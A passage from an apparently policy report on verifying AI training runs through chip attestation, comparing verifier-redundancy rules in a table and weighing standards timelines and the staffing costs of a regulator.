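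It would not need to buy anything from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Intel's verifier, which also works with sovereign clouds according to *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), could replace the regulator's. But Intel relies on Nvidia for GPU evidence, so this would not help if Nvidia refused to provide it.

The timing of a refusal also matters, because if Nvidia revoked the chips' certificates on day 60, the customer would already have used about €18 million of computing. Nvidia might have a good reason, such as a serious security flaw, so the regulator could not just ignore the revocation. But it could let the run continue for a limited time under physical inspection while the customer fixed the problem or appealed. The rule should set out this procedure in advance, because a small company could not afford to leave 4,096 chips idle while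 officials worked one out.

### More verifiers, slow standards and small regulators

Adding verifiers can make a system weaker. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of accepting a false report and is out of service for 0.1 per cent of the year. If their failures are independent, the result depends on how many have to agree:

| Rule for accepting a report | Chance of accepting a false one | Time per year without a decision |
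|---|---|---|
| One verifier only | 1% | 8.8 hours |
| Any one of three | 3% | Almost none |
| All three | 0.0001% | 26 hours |
| At least two of three | 0.03% | About 2 minutes |

Letting developers choose their own verifier is therefore the worst option for security, since a dishonest developer would look for the weakest. Requiring two out of three does much better than a single verifier on both counts. However, the failures would not be fully independent if all three verifiers relied on Nvidia's fingerprints or ran the same version of Veraison, because a mistake in either could make them all fail at once. The regulator would get more protection from combining different kinds of evidence, such as one attestation, one electricity meter and a re-run of 60 segments.

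Open standards take years to develop. The Internet Engineering Task Force set up its working group on attestation in 2019, published the general architecture in 2023 and finished its common token format in 2025. Nvidia released three generations of AI chips in those six years. Waiting for every manufacturer to adopt one format might take a long time, so a regulator could start by accepting any format that the manufacturer has published in full and that anyone may use for free, and move to a common format later.

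The shortage of public staff is harder to solve. Keeping one person on duty around the clock takes about five employees, if each works 1,800 hours a year. A verifier with two people always on duty and five more to maintain the software would need about 15. At €120,000 each, they would cost €1.8 million a year. A 1 per cent fee on six training runs like the Belgian one would cover that, but the regulator would still have to compete with AI companies, which can pay far more, for people who understand chip security.

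Supervising a whole industry takes many more people. Egan and Heim note that the 2024 US federal budget gave the Treasury's financial crimes office $229 million and 350 staff. They also warn that a regulator with less expertise than the companies it oversees is vulnerable to capture, and recommend that it seek help from independent researchers and from countries with more experience regulating AI. A shared European verifier could serve many regulators with one team, but the Belgian company would then depend on one more institution.
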